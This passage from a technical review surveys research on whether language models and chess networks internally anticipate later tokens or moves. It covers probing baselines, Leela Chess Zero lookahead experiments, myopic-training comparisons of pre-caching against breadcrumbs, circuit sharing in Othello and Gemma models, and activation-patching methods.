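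For future tokens, the test needs to be reversed to measure whether the state adds anything to q. It would be unsurprising if q added nothing to the state, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the state. Wang and colleagues' evidence that the state adds something comes from the probe's better benchmark scores. They also report rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.47 between probe scores and log-probabilities, but this is weaker evidence of separate information, since an inaccurate probe would also correlate weakly with the probabilities.

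A gain over q could also arise because the model's hidden state encodes more about the next token than its output reflects. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) found this early in training. After 1,000 training steps, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The decoder from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, favored the correct "are". In that model and a larger one, a linear probe could read whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it.

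On corpus targets, such a gap could let a future-token probe beat q with no information about the later token. The probe could predict the next token better than the model does and then predict that token's usual successor. This matters most for studies that follow lookahead across training. Researchers can check for it by training a k=1 probe on the same states and composing its forecast with the bigram table. The problem doesn't arise for greedy or sampled targets, because in those cases the model's own output determines the next token.

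### Confident and uncertain positions

The composed baseline would probably become more accurate as the model's confidence in its next token rises, because when the model is nearly certain of one token, such as "New", the baseline has only that token to extend. Pal and colleagues' decoder also became more accurate as confidence rose. Researchers should therefore compare the probe with the baseline on predictions made with similar confidence.

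Grouping positions by entropy is better than grouping them by top probability. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If 32 tokens share it equally, the entropy is 3.5 bits, and the composed baseline has to spread its forecast over the successors of all of them. Top probability would put these two positions in the same group.

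A later token can also be easier to predict than the next one. After "You can have tea or coffee, whichever you", the next word might be "like", "prefer" or "want", but a full stop is likely to follow any of them. A probe can therefore predict the full stop without knowing the next word. It may still be using the sentence structure visible in the text so far, so a high score where the next token is uncertain rules out only the possibility that the probe infers the later token from the next one.

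### The same next token with different later tokens

The most direct test uses prompts that share a next token but diverge afterwards, such as the ones about Madison Square Garden and the Superdome. The model writes "New" after both. If its next-token distributions for the two prompts are identical, the composed baseline makes the same prediction for both and can be right for at most one. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proves more generally that when the correct answer switches within a pair but a decoder's inputs stay the same, the decoder can't average more than 50%.

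Researchers should match the whole next-token distribution as closely as they can, not only the top token. GPT-J might give "Manhattan" a probability of 0.02 after the first prompt and almost zero after the second, and that small difference would be enough to identify the city. Researchers should also run the composed baseline and a logit probe on the pairs. If either scores well above 50%, the answer can still be predicted from the next-token distribution.

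Sion tested a related question, whether a model's state encodes where an option it did not choose would have led. The models read the rules of a small symbolic world and chose a path. On 293 pairs of worlds, a probe on the hidden states got both worlds in a pair right only 2.0% of the time, against 19.5% for a baseline that received the text and the model's choice. In a follow-up, Sion found that a decoder that identified the chosen option could infer the target by elimination. A redesigned experiment kept the choice and the vectors for the candidate options the same within each pair. The probe then scored 52.1%, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.18). Sion doesn't treat this as proof that the information is absent.

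Sion's work on the redesigned experiment also exposed a problem with scoring pairs. A probe that guesses each answer independently gets both right 25% of the time. But a probe that always gives the two prompts different answers, "York" for one and "Orleans" for the other, gets both right half the time even if it has no information about which is which. After simulations showed this, Sion dropped the 25% threshold and scored each world separately against 50%, treating related worlds as a group in the significance test.

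A probe that passes the matched-pair test has information about the later token that the next-token distribution lacks. For the two arenas, that information could be just the name of the building.

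## Tasks built so that surface patterns do not give the answer

Researchers can also account for ordinary predictability before they train a probe by choosing cases where a shallow predictor fails. They then check whether the probe can still read the future from the hidden state. Ma and Rui's rhyming couplets partly follow this approach, as does a synthetic task that Wu and colleagues built from sine functions. The clearest early example comes from chess.

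### Chess puzzles that a weak network cannot solve

Neural chess engines usually pair a network with a search program that tries out many sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural engine at the time. This left a policy network, a transformer with 109 million parameters that reads the board once and gives every legal move a probability. Any lookahead has to happen in that single pass.

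In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the knight move is at k=1 and the rook move is at k=3. White plays the knight move to make the rook move possible, since without it the knight move only gives away a piece.

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles on the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move for the player at every turn. They kept the puzzles that met three conditions:

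1. Little Demon 2, a much smaller network with 390,000 parameters, gives no more than 10% to any of the player's moves in the solution.
2. Leela gives at least 50% to every one of those moves.
3. Little Demon 2 gives at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. The first condition removes puzzles that rules of thumb can solve. The second ensures that the correct moves are also the ones Leela would play, so the corpus and greedy targets are the same for the player's moves. The third condition keeps the line forced, because the third move would be unpredictable if the opponent had several good replies.

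Leela treats each of the 64 squares like a token and holds one hidden state per square in each layer. The probe compares the state at the square where the first move lands, h<sub>1</sub>, with the state h<sub>y</sub> at every square y:

p(third move lands on y) = softmax<sub>y</sub>(h<sub>y</sub><sup>T</sup>U<sup>T</sup>Vh<sub>1</sub> + c)

U and V are learned matrices and c is a learned constant. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece comes from. The landing-square probe's accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

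Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela uses this information. For each puzzle they made a corrupted board, for example by removing a pawn, that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected Little Demon 2. They copied states from the corrupted run into the normal run, one square and layer at a time. At layer 10, replacing the state at the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Outside that square, the first move's landing square, and the changed square, replacing the state at the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

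Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head (a component that moves information between squares) that often links the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting that single link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Stopping the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

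These interventions are much stronger evidence of lookahead than the probe accuracy alone. Leela's internal state at a future move's square affects which move it chooses now. Most probing studies don't test this half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning.

### What the filter excludes

The filter rules out only the shortcuts available to Little Demon 2. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, and a network between the two in size could recognise many more patterns without calculating any moves ahead. A sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook check on the h-file might be such a pattern. One could repeat the filtering with a series of stronger networks and see whether the probe's accuracy and the patching effects persist.

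Filtering also changes the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single link between the third and first moves mattered less than the head's other links combined.

The filter doesn't provide a baseline for the probe either. Jenner and colleagues compared the probe only with one on a random network, which is a weak baseline. A probe on Little Demon 2's own states would have been a useful addition. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) uses stronger baselines for an image-generating model that learned to draw its move on the board. One baseline describes the pieces around each square, and another adds the true first move, much like a text-only baseline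 that is also given the next token. The model's features predicted both future moves better than either baseline. Features from before the chess training did only about as well as the board description, so the advantage came from that training. However, a plain description of the board is still a weak baseline if the predictor trained on it can't compute tactics.

If the same filter were used on ordinary text, GPT-J's better knowledge of facts could be mistaken for look-ahead. For example, "Madison Square Garden is located in" would pass the filter if the small language model had never learned where the arena is. This is less of a problem in chess, because the rules are the same for both networks and the solution follows from the position.

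### How a chess network differs from a language model

Leela keeps no internal state between turns, so its representation of the third move can't be preparation for playing that move later. The representation is probably there because it helps choose the first move. A language model can use its earlier internal states at later positions, so it could also store information purely for later use. The chess study therefore gives no evidence about pre-caching.

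Future moves also have an obvious location in Leela. Its output layer scores a move using the states at the move's starting and landing squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that future moves would be represented at those squares too. A word that a language model hasn't written yet has no position of its own, so a researcher who finds nothing at one position may have looked in the wrong place.

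Leela's training also differs from a language model's. Leela learned to reproduce the results of an earlier network's searches, so its training targets already reflected look-ahead. Human-written text gives a language model a much less direct signal of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly and that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

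### Later work on game-playing networks

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis of Leela to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still above a random network's. The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle, and the attention head from the earlier study mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the square of the first move.

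Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it evaluates both. Probes could read the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect unless the player also moved there. Cruz notes that patching can miss indirect effects and that the study can't determine whether Leela plans or does "sophisticated pattern matching".

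Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles that a middle layer solves but the final output gets wrong. A probe could still read the correct third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and the interventions had similar but somewhat smaller effects. The last layers had shifted the choice towards safer moves, and steering Leela away from them recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. A probe can therefore read a continuation that the network has computed but does not play. A study that uses only greedy targets would count that continuation as an error.

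Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar failure in a newer Leela network. The network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. The researchers traced the error to features that overweighted defensive concerns around a pawn on g2 and pushed the network towards a more cautious move. They also found that the network computes its candidate moves largely in parallel.

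The evidence extends beyond chess. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues used probes to find plans in the internal states of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. They then showed that changing those plans changed the agent's behaviour.

### Grammar and path-finding tasks for language models

*Internal Planning in Language Models* studied transformers that generate text one token at a time on artificial tasks. In the first, the model continues sequences from an artificial grammar, where local rules largely determine what comes next. In the second, it reads the connections, in random order, between numbered nodes in a small network and writes a path from node 1 to node 2. The other nodes are renumbered in every example, so the model can't learn that one number usually follows another.

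A short path has two nodes between the start (node 1) and the goal (node 2), and a long path has four. Each example contains two correct paths and one or two decoys that start at node 1 but never reach node 2. For instance, "1 11 8 2" and "1 17 13 2" could both be correct answers in a typical short example.

The study measured how much the states on the prompt reveal about later states:

1. Collect the hidden states at every prompt position and in every layer except the last, about 591,000 numbers for a short path.
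2. Train a network to compress them into one of 256 codes, from which a decoder reconstructs the states as well as it can.
3. Compress the last-layer state at each later position into one of 64 codes in the same way.
4. Count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate their mutual information.

In the grammar task, the mutual information fell quickly with distance. For the state that determines the token at k=11, it was about a fifth of its value at k=1. In the path task, the mutual information stayed high, and for short paths the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than the first. The study suggests that the model may work backwards from the goal.

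To test whether the states also contain alternatives, the study took examples that the model had solved. It then compared how much information the model's encoding of the prompt contained about the correct path the model didn't choose and about a decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the encoding contained more information about the unused correct path. The study tested both models trained in the usual way and models trained to predict several tokens at once.

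| Model | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token training | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

A simpler explanation fits both findings. Only two connections in the prompt include the goal, and they link it to the last intermediate node of each correct path (nodes 8 and 13 in the example). A code that recorded only which nodes are next to the goal would be informative about the second intermediate node and the unused path, but not about the decoy. Looking up those nodes would be a sensible first step in working backwards, but a text-only predictor could do it just as easily. The study has no such predictor and warns against treating mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

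The codes are also very coarse. Each of the 256 codes carries at most 8 bits, but identifying the two intermediate nodes of a short path takes about 9.3 bits. For short paths, the relative reconstruction error was 0.75, where a decoder that outputs only zeros scores 1. The measurement therefore misses much of what the states contain, perhaps including parts of a plan.

In the grammar task, ordinary probes gave inconclusive results both when predicting tokens and when predicting the model's later hidden states, where their errors were similar at every distance. The study attributes this to the limits of probing, but it reports no probes on the path task, where the mutual information suggested a longer horizon. The probes in the grammar task may have found little about later tokens because the hidden states contained little information about them.

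The study also criticizes usable information because multiplying the target by a constant can make the measure arbitrarily large. Its example uses numerical targets and squared error. The problem doesn't arise when a probe predicts tokens and the loss is in bits, since tokens have no scale.

### From artificial tasks to ordinary text

The same study trained a model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, but used it only to find which layers and earlier positions are most informative about upcoming predictions. These were the last layers and the most recent tokens. The study didn't test how far ahead the states are informative about upcoming tokens in natural text, or whether they contain alternatives.

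Results don't always carry over even between similar artificial tasks. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses star graphs, in which several branches lead away from one node and the model must name the first node on the branch that reaches the goal. The branches have equal length and structure, so the model can't find the answer from a branch's length or number of connections. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), models with ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy on a star graph task however much data they had, while models that also learned to predict one further token reached 100% with 500,000 examples. Yet in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, models with only next-token training reached 92% accuracy on short paths. The shape of the graph and the training setup seem able to determine whether a model learns to look ahead at all.

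*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed the internal states of language models as they wrote out their reasoning, to predict up to eight tokens ahead. Accuracy generally fell with distance, especially on tasks that depend on meaning and factual knowledge. The probes could predict further ahead only on structured tasks, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. But the written reasoning on those tasks follows a regular pattern, so a predictor that reads only the text might also predict several tokens ahead.

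## Training experiments that block preparation for later tokens

Baselines and specially built tasks can show that a trained model's hidden state contains information about a later token, but not why the model learned to put it there. To find out why, researchers can train a second model with no incentive to prepare for later tokens and compare it with a normal one.

Wu and colleagues developed this method to distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, a model computes features because they help at later positions, even if they are irrelevant to the next token. Breadcrumbs are features computed for the next token that also happen to be useful at later positions. A representation of "New York" at the token "in" could easily be a breadcrumb, while a representation of "Austin" at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" is more likely to be pre-cached.

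### How an error at one position changes earlier states

Suppose the training text is "Madison Square Garden is located in New York". The model predicts every next token in the sentence, and each prediction has its own loss. The loss for "York" changes what the model computes at "in" as follows:

1. At "New", the model has to predict "York". Its attention reads the hidden states at earlier positions, including the one at "in".
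2. The model gives "York" some probability. The lower the probability, the larger the loss.
3. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each number in the network affected the loss, runs backwards from the prediction to the state at "New", and from there through attention to the state at "in".
4. It continues to the weights that produced the state at "in". Training adjusts those weights so that a similar state will be more useful for predicting "York" next time.

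Wu and colleagues write this down by treating each position i as if it had its own copy of the weights, θ<sub>i</sub>. If ℓ<sub>j</sub> is the loss of the prediction made at position j, the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights, apart from its sign) is

Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≥i</sub> ∂ℓ<sub>j</sub>/∂θ<sub>i</sub>

The terms with j = i train each position to predict its own next token. The off-diagonal terms, with j > i, reward pre-caching because they train position i to help with later predictions. A 64-token sequence has 64 next-token terms and 2,016 off-diagonal terms. Even so, when Wu and colleagues measured both groups over the training of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the next-token terms together were consistently larger than the off-diagonal terms.

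Myopic training removes the off-diagonal terms. When attention at "New" reads the state at "in", it receives an exact copy, but backpropagation treats the copy as a constant and stops there. The model can still learn, at "New", to find and use whatever the state at "in" contains, but it can't learn to change that state to help predict "York".

Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure can reach weights that best predict the next token, given what earlier positions supply. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) loss, which real networks don't have, so it is a reason to expect the method to work for language models but not a guarantee.

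### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

The myopia gap is the lowest loss any myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model of the same design can reach. If the gap is near zero, breadcrumbs are enough for good predictions. If it is large, good predictions require preparation that the next-token loss alone doesn't reward.

A normally trained model may pre-cache even if the gap is small, because the gap is a net effect. Ignoring the future improves predictions at the current position but worsens later ones. If the improvement were 0.5 and the damage 0.6, the gap would be only 0.1, even though preparation was using a lot of the normal model's capacity.

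The local myopia bonus measures how much next-token accuracy a particular trained model gives up to prepare for later tokens. The researcher freezes this normal model and trains a new one of the same design, which takes all its information about earlier positions from the frozen model's states. No later position reads the new model's own states, so training optimizes them only for predicting the next token. If the new model predicts the next token much better than the normal one, the normal model was giving up accuracy to prepare.

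A bonus near zero is harder to interpret, because the normal model may not pre-cache, or it may do so with capacity it didn't need for anything else. The bonus is also defined using the best possible replacement model, so the improvement from one trained replacement is a lower bound on its true value.

### Tasks that require preparation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues designed a task in which preparation is the only efficient strategy. Each position n receives a random number x<sub>n</sub> and a switch z<sub>n</sub>, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The correct output is

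y<sub>n</sub> = z<sub>n</sub> × [sin(10x<sub>n−1</sub>) + … + sin(10x<sub>n−10</sub>)] + (1 − z<sub>n</sub>) × x<sub>n</sub>

When the switch is off, the model only has to repeat its input. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the previous ten inputs. No position needs the sine of its own input, so a model that computes sin(10x<sub>n</sub>) at position n must be doing so for later positions.

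In these two-layer transformers, an efficient solution computes one sine per position in the first layer and uses attention in the second layer to collect ten of them. Without preparation, the second layer has to compute the sum of the sines from ten raw numbers in a single step, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

The table shows the error divided by p, which makes the columns comparable, after training on 30 million sequences. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

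| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The normal models nearly solved the task, while the myopic models did little or no better than always predicting zero. Linear probes on the normal models showed that, after the first layer, the state at position n contained sin(10x<sub>n</sub>) but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, it contained the earlier sines too.

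The probes could not have computed the sines themselves. The correlation between x and sin(10x) is less than 10<sup>−20</sup>, so a linear probe can extract practically nothing about the sine from the raw input. Ordinary text always contains some usable information about later words, so probes on it never have a baseline this close to zero.

At p = 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. The model still computes the sine every time, because training favors preparation that helps on average, even if most of it goes unused.

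Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture to multiply numbers written one digit per token. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the normal model got 99% of the products exactly right and the myopic model got 26%.

They then padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros to a length of ten. The extra zeros are easy to predict, so any computation at those positions is useful only for later ones. The normal model improved with the longer padding and reached 99% on pairs of five-digit numbers. The myopic model fell from 39% to 5%, possibly because longer inputs also make it harder for attention to find the right digits.

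### GPT-2 on ordinary text

Ordinary text might not require any preparation of this kind. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, with each sequence cut to 64 tokens. They compared four models:

| Model | What a position can read from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
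| Normal | states trained to help with later tokens as well | 3.28 |
| Myopic | states trained only to predict their own next token | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | states of the frozen normal model | 3.26 |
| Bigram transformer | nothing | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12 and the local myopia bonus is 0.02. Access to earlier positions improves the normal model's result by 2.05, from 5.33 to 3.28, and the myopic model gets 1.93 of that improvement, or 94%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models of this size mostly rely on breadcrumbs.

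On a long sample from PG-19, a collection of books, the myopic model predicted the first few tokens of a window better than the normal model did, then fell behind as more text accumulated. This is what one would expect if the normal model uses some of its early computation to help predict later tokens.

The design probably misses some preparation. The training sequences are 64 tokens long, so a feature that only becomes useful a hundred tokens later cannot develop. The comparison is also a weak test for rare cases, because 0.12 is an average over all tokens and preparation for one word in a thousand would barely change it.

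### Does preparation increase with model size?

Wu and colleagues next took Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and trained each on 10 million sequences from the Pile, once normally and once myopically. The gap in loss between the two versions grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

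These runs started from the published Pythia models, because 10 million sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch. Myopic training stops rewarding the pre-cached features those models learned in normal training but may leave many of them in place, which would make the gap look too small. The gap could also look too large, because the myopic run has to adapt to a new objective while the normal run continues as before. Either bias might change with model size. The batch size also shrank from 512 sequences for the smallest models to 64 for the largest, so the largest model received eight times as many updates. For these reasons, the direction of the trend is more credible than its steepness.

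No published study appears to have repeated this comparison on larger models. Later evidence about size comes from models that were already trained, and it mostly supports the same conclusion. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models choose "an" before writing a word like "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Ma and Rui found that a coming rhyme becomes easier to read from the hidden state as models grow, though few of the models used the probed state.

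Filler tokens now help some large models too. In 2024, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and maths benchmarks when meaningless tokens such as dots came before the answer. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* later found that Claude Opus 4.5, answering maths problems without any written reasoning, improved from 45% to 51% when filler such as a counting sequence came before the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, swapping the stored states at filler positions between two examples also swapped the answers of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Predicting the next number in a counting sequence doesn't require knowing the maths problem, so these models compute something at the filler positions that helps only with later tokens.

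The myopic experiments tested only next-token training, but today's models have also had other kinds. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct earlier words whatever the model would have written. A model that failed to prepare for "accountant" would still see "an" before predicting the noun. In reinforcement learning on a model's own output, a model that wrote "a" would have to continue from it, so the pressure to plan may be greater.

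### Features that come from shared weights

A later token can also influence an earlier state without pre-caching. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training builds a feature for one position, the model will often compute it at others, including positions where it is useless. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. It might explain part of the filler-token results, since a model that has learned to work on a maths problem while reading it may continue to do so while reading dots.

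Rofin and colleagues divide the training signal for one hidden state into three parts, according to the path that the gradient takes:

- The direct part passes through the state from the loss on its own next token.
- The pre-cached part passes through the state from losses at later positions.
- The shared part doesn't pass through the state at all and changes it only because other positions use the same weights.

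The three parts add up exactly to the total gradient. To find out which of them produced a given feature, the researchers train a small model and fit a linear probe for the feature. They then retrain the model from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. At each step of this second run, they calculate how far each part of the update moves the state, along the probe's direction, towards its final value. Each part's influence on the feature is the sum of these movements over all steps.

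They tried this on a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A probe can read from such a model which player owns each square. At any point in a game, some squares matter for the next move and some don't. Rofin and colleagues counted an occupied square as useful if changing its owner would change the set of legal moves. The table gives 95% intervals for the influence of each part:

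| Part of the training signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The model represented the useless squares less accurately than the useful ones, as expected without a direct signal. The shared part appears to have contributed more to its representation of the useless squares than the pre-cached part did. A probe can therefore read information that has no use for the next prediction, even though little of it came from preparation. The exact proportions are uncertain because the measurement covers one training run and the 16 central squares, and the influences varied a lot between positions.

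In the Texas example, a probe could find "Austin" at "Texas" even if the model had not prepared it for later, although preparation would be the usual inference. The model must retrieve the capital of Texas at other positions, such as after "The capital of Texas is", and the same weights may retrieve it wherever "Texas" occurs, which myopic training would not prevent.

Rofin and colleagues also trained very small language models, with only four layers, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap of 0.76 is about six times GPT-2's, which doesn't fit a simple rule that pre-caching grows with model size. Training lasted only 1,000 steps, and the myopic models were behind from very early on, so part of the gap may reflect slower learning. Wu and colleagues had already described pre-caching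 as depending on both the architecture and the data, and gaps from such different setups are hard to compare.

The loss of 3.29 shows that preparation helped a lot in this setting, and the probes suggest what it was for. Parts of speech and grammatical roles were about equally easy to read from both kinds of model, so learning simple syntax didn't depend on preparation. The exception was a feature for how far into the original story a token came. In the middle layers, the pre-cached part influenced this feature more than the direct part did, and the pre-cached part's influence appeared only partway through training. Representing that a story is near its end may well help a model finish it coherently, but it is not a plan for any particular word.

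### Are the decodable features the prepared ones?

Training a large model twice is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues used an approximation that needs only the finished model. They took candidate features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of thousands of features, few of them active at once. For each feature w they followed the same procedure:

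1. Collect varied texts in which the feature is very active, and keep the ten tokens that follow the most active position.
2. Remove the feature from the hidden state at that position.
3. Measure how much the model's probabilities change for the next token and for each later token.
4. Divide the total change for the later tokens by the change for the next one, and average the result over the texts.

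In the offsets used here, the ratio is

Q(w) = (change at k=2 + change at k=3 + …) / (change at k=1)

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.20 and later predictions by a total of 0.05, Q is 0.25. If it changes the next prediction by 0.001 and later predictions by a total of 0.5, Q is 500. Rofin and colleagues show that, close to the finished model, Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence.

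Q ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were overrepresented at both ends of this range. A feature for class and method definitions in programs had the highest value, and a feature for the article "An" had one of the lowest.

The largest Q values are probably inflated. In code, the next token is often nearly certain, so removing any single feature barely changes the prediction. Dividing by that small change makes Q enormous, even if the feature's effect on later tokens is modest.

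Next, they trained linear maps to predict later tokens from Gemma's hidden state, up to five tokens beyond the next one (k=2 to k=6). They used text from the Pile and decoded each map's output with Gemma's final decoder. This method resembles the hidden-state probe in Future Lens. If a feature helps to predict later tokens, the map should use its direction, so they measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions the map used most. At every distance, features with a high Q tended to match less closely.

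Rofin and colleagues call this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis" and conclude that look-ahead in language models doesn't come from implicit planning. The breadcrumbs claim is reasonable for this model and this kind of decoder, because most of what a linear map can read about the next few tokens of ordinary text seems to come from features that mainly affect the next token. The conclusion about implicit planning goes further than the experiment supports.

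A linear map would favour such features even in a model that also plans. The easiest way to predict "York" at k=2 is to detect "New" in the state and predict the word that usually follows it. Whatever encodes "New" has a large effect on the next token and therefore a low Q, so the correlation may mostly reflect ordinary predictability. A better test would combine the next-token probabilities with a bigram table as a baseline, train the map to predict only what the baseline misses, and then compare the map's directions with Q.

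The map also has trouble with features like those that had the highest Q. A feature for class definitions may slightly change the predictions for many later tokens without identifying any of them. The model could compute it entirely to prepare for later tokens, and it could still be almost useless for guessing the fourth token ahead. Later layers and attention can use such a feature to predict a specific word, but a linear map has to do so in one step.

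The analysis could easily miss rare planning because it gave equal weight to each of its 14,565 features. If a hundred of them represented planned words, they would make up 0.7% of the sample and hardly affect the correlation. The maps also stopped at k=6, while the rhymes in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break. Gemma 2 2B may also be too small to show much planning, since the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model could not even anticipate "an".

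Finally, as Rofin and colleagues point out, Q describes only the neighbourhood of the finished model. If a feature develops early in training because it helps predict later tokens, and the model then also uses it to predict the next token, its final Q will be low even though the pre-cached part of the gradient produced it. Only the method with two training runs would show this, and nobody has applied it to a model of Gemma's size.

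A more direct test of the breadcrumbs account would be to train the same future-token probes on a normal and a myopic language model that read the same text. If breadcrumbs explain why the probes succeed, the probes should do about as well on both models. Neither study reports this comparison. Rofin and colleagues probed their myopic language models for grammar and story position, and Wu and colleagues used future-related probes only on the sine task.

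### What a feature was learned for and what it does

Wu and colleagues define breadcrumbs and pre-caching by what a model gains from a feature during training, not by how the model uses the feature in a given sentence. A model can learn a feature because it helps predict later tokens but not use it for them in a particular sentence, or learn it to predict the next token and also use it for later ones.

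In "Someone who handles financial records is", the next token should be "an", because the word after it will be "accountant". A representation of "accountant" at "is" helps predict "an", so training would reward it even if no gradient came from later positions. In Wu and colleagues' terms, it could be a pure breadcrumb. Yet if the model uses it both to choose "an" and then to write "accountant", it meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, which depends on what the representation causes, not how it arose. Some earlier work, including that of Wu and colleagues, concentrates on representations that don't help with the next token, as Hanna and Ameisen remark, and so excludes some of the clearest examples of planning in language.

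The sine task is the opposite case. At p = 0.01, the model learned to compute each sine only for use at later positions, but about nine times out of ten no later position used it. So a feature can be pre-cached in the strictest sense and still have no effect on the output in most of the texts where it appears.

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gives an example from large trained models. The prompt contains a rule, such as that an order can be cancelled only if its status is "pending", and then the status. Li replaced the model's stored states for the status with those for a different value and left all later states alone. The model's decision did not change. It depended on the states at later tokens, many of them punctuation marks, where the model had already stored its conclusion while reading the prompt. Copying in the states from another run at the eight most influential of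 these positions recovered 74% to 79% of the change in the decision, while copying them at eight random later positions recovered at most 3.5%.

The next token after a punctuation mark in a fixed prompt rarely depends on whether the order can be cancelled, so this looks like preparation. It is good evidence that the model stores a conclusion early and uses it later. But Li's experiment doesn't show which part of the training signal produced this behavior. It may be pre-caching, or the model may have learned to draw conclusions where the next token depends on them and now draws them everywhere. Distinguishing the two would require training a myopic or untied version of an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch.

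The training experiments have the reverse limitation. Myopic training produces a different model, and comparing its loss with the original's gives an average over millions of tokens. Even if the myopia gap were zero, the original model might still hold "accountant" in its state at "is" and use it two tokens later. Comparing training losses can't show whether it does so in that sentence, because that depends on what its later positions read.

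## Interventions on the states that carry the future word

To find out what information later positions use, a researcher has to change a hidden state and observe what the model writes afterwards. A probe can't show this, because it decodes information whether or not the model uses it.

Researchers change states in several ways. Patching, as in the Superdome example, copies over everything the other text left in the state. Steering adds a direction to the state, usually the average difference between two groups of texts. Feature suppression turns down only the feature for a particular word or sound, as found by a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder (a similar network that imitates one component of the model). The result is more specific, but the method finds nothing if the autoencoder or transcoder never learned a feature for that word.

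### Rabbit and habit

Much of this research started from a 2025 Anthropic study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. A model could instead write any plausible words and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

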